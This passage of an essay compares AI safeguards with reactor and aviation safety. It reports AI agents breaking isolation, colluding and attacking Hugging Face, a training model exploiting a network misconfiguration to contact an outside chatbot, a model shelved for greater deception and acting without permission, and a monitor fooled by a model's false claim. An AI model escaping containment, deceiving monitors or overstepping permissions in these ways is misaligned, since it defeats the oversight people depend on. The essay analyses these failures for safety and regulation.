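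He also wants attempted misbehaviour to count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. Aviation investigators already treat near misses this way. An attempt that one barrier stopped shows how much the company depends on that barrier.

### Whether the barriers fail separately

OpenAI describes three safeguards that reinforce each other. Alignment training makes a model less likely to attempt harm, security measures limit what it can reach, and monitoring detects what it does. These safeguards resemble a reactor's barriers, and their combined protection depends on whether one cause can defeat several of them.

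In July 2026 all three fell short in one incident. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents took part in the test. They were supposed to be isolated, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Training had failed to restrain more than half of the agents, and containment had failed to stop them from communicating with each other or reaching outside systems.

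Monitoring did not make up for this. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The agents were taking part in a test of hacking ability, and OpenAI said in August that its monitoring had concentrated instead on internal deployments and major training runs, which it considered the highest-risk work.

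The failures had common causes. The ability that made the agents worth testing also helped them get out. The 1,200 agents were not a check on one another because agents that share a model tend to share its faults, just as identical diesel generators tend to share theirs.

In a second escape, on 20 September, a model in training used a configuration error in the system that looks up web addresses to contact an outside chatbot. The monitor caught it, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Containment failed and monitoring worked, so the two can fail separately, but one success is little evidence of how often they will.

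Suppose a model escapes in 1 run in 1,000 and the monitor misses 1 in 20 of the bad actions in its tests. If the two failures are independent, 1 run in 20,000 ends in an unnoticed escape. But a model clever enough to find a hole in the network may also be good at looking harmless. If the monitor misses half of the real escapes, unnoticed escapes happen ten times as often, in 1 run in 2,000, and tests on ordinary misbehaviour would not reveal the higher miss rate.

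Several of OpenAI's measures do protect independence. The automated graders that score a model in training must not see its written reasoning. Otherwise the model could earn rewards for reasoning that looks innocent, and the monitors that read this reasoning would lose their best evidence. OpenAI also recommends storing records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them.

Its stopping mechanism, Control Room, works in the software that every request to a model passes through, not in each experiment's code. If Control Room breaks down, the models stop answering. In many reactors, electromagnets likewise hold up the control rods, so the rods drop into the core when the power fails. Control Room can stop a job within 35 seconds of a decision, but deciding may take much longer. Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and staff then had another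 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm.

Other plans make the barriers more alike. The monitor is itself a model, and if one company trains it and the model it watches on similar data, the two may share blind spots, as separately written versions of a program do. Anthropic saw this earlier, when a monitor accepted a model's false claim that everything around it was simulated. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models.

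The barriers also change over a model's life. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it relies on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it can't yet count on alignment. As a model gains broader access, the company relies more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. An AI model leaves its strongest containment just before the public starts using it, whereas a reactor keeps its containment throughout its life.

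### Testing against a defined attacker

The NRC deals with sabotage by describing an attacker and staging mock assaults on the plant. OpenAI tests its own containment in much the same way, using teams of its strongest models that try to reach the internet, break through security boundaries and contact agents they should be isolated from. The last of these matches what happened in July.

This substitute may carry over most directly, because it needs no estimate of how often a model would try to escape. But an AI company has to replace its attacker with every new model, while the NRC can keep the same one for years. OpenAI recommends using copies saved during the training run, so that the containment is tested against something close to the model it has to hold. These copies don't exist until the run is under way, so the early part of the run depends on tests with weaker models.

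### Who checks from outside

An aircraft manufacturer can't put an airliner into passenger service until the FAA or a foreign counterpart has approved the design against published rules. None of the arrangements for AI gives an outsider a similar power to block deployment.

Embedded evaluators come closest in what they can see. Anthropic committed in September to giving third-party evaluators permanent, employee-level access, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive pledged to match it. An evaluator working inside the company could spot a problem months before a regulator received an application. But the pledges cover access, and each company still decides whether to train or release a model.

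The Associated Press reported that six technology companies signed a White House accord that month covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court. Illinois will require audits by law from 2028, but an audit is different from permission, since a company can usually keep trading after its accountants criticise its books.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning an industry body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. 李 reported in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that it would support testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. The founders had not decided whether it should test models itself and did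 not expect to include Meta at first.

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes the body as modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves. The comparison makes the plan look stronger than it is, because brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA.

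Auditors also need protection from the influence of the companies that pay them. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and use standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient firm. They also propose that another body audit the auditors.

Official certifiers can also depend too heavily on the industry, as the FAA did when it let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. But the FAA could still ground the aircraft for 20 months after the crashes, and no AI auditor has a comparable power.

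### What aviation had that AI lacks

If Downer is right that aviation owes its reliability to long service, slow design changes and thorough accident investigation, copying aviation's graded rigour will not be enough for AI.

AI developers have some service data, and they can learn from it as aircraft manufacturers do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from those failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

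But lessons from one version may not apply to the next. In September, less than a month after GPT-6 Astra went on sale, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after finding that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more willing to proceed without permission. OpenAI caught the problem before release, which counts in favour of its testing, but the older model's good behaviour did not predict its successor's. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, and want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop holding.

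Shared investigation of AI incidents is only partly in place. OpenAI and METR both published reports on the July attack, and OpenAI's guidelines call for publishing the findings of later investigations. After an airliner crash, a government agency can legally collect the evidence whether or not the manufacturer agrees.

### The precedent of reactors before 1975

A regulator doesn't have to wait for these conditions. American officials required barriers in reactors before anybody could calculate the risk. Similarly, an AI regulator could require companies to train models without internet access, monitor every agent that uses tools, and keep the means of stopping a model separate from the model. An inspector could check each of these without knowing any failure rates. OpenAI already says that responsible training means no live internet access, which is roughly like building a reactor far from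 town.

This is a strong argument for requiring barriers now, but the early reactor rules had weaknesses that only better analysis could reveal. As plants grew larger in the 1960s, engineers realised that a melting core might break through the containment, so the regulator had to rely more on emergency cooling to prevent a meltdown. The Browns Ferry fire burned cables that served several safety systems. Similarly, a sandbox built for one AI model may be inadequate for the next, and separate safeguards may share a hidden weakness.

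In late 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross an agreed capability threshold, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds, whereas the early reactor regulator had the authority to refuse a licence.
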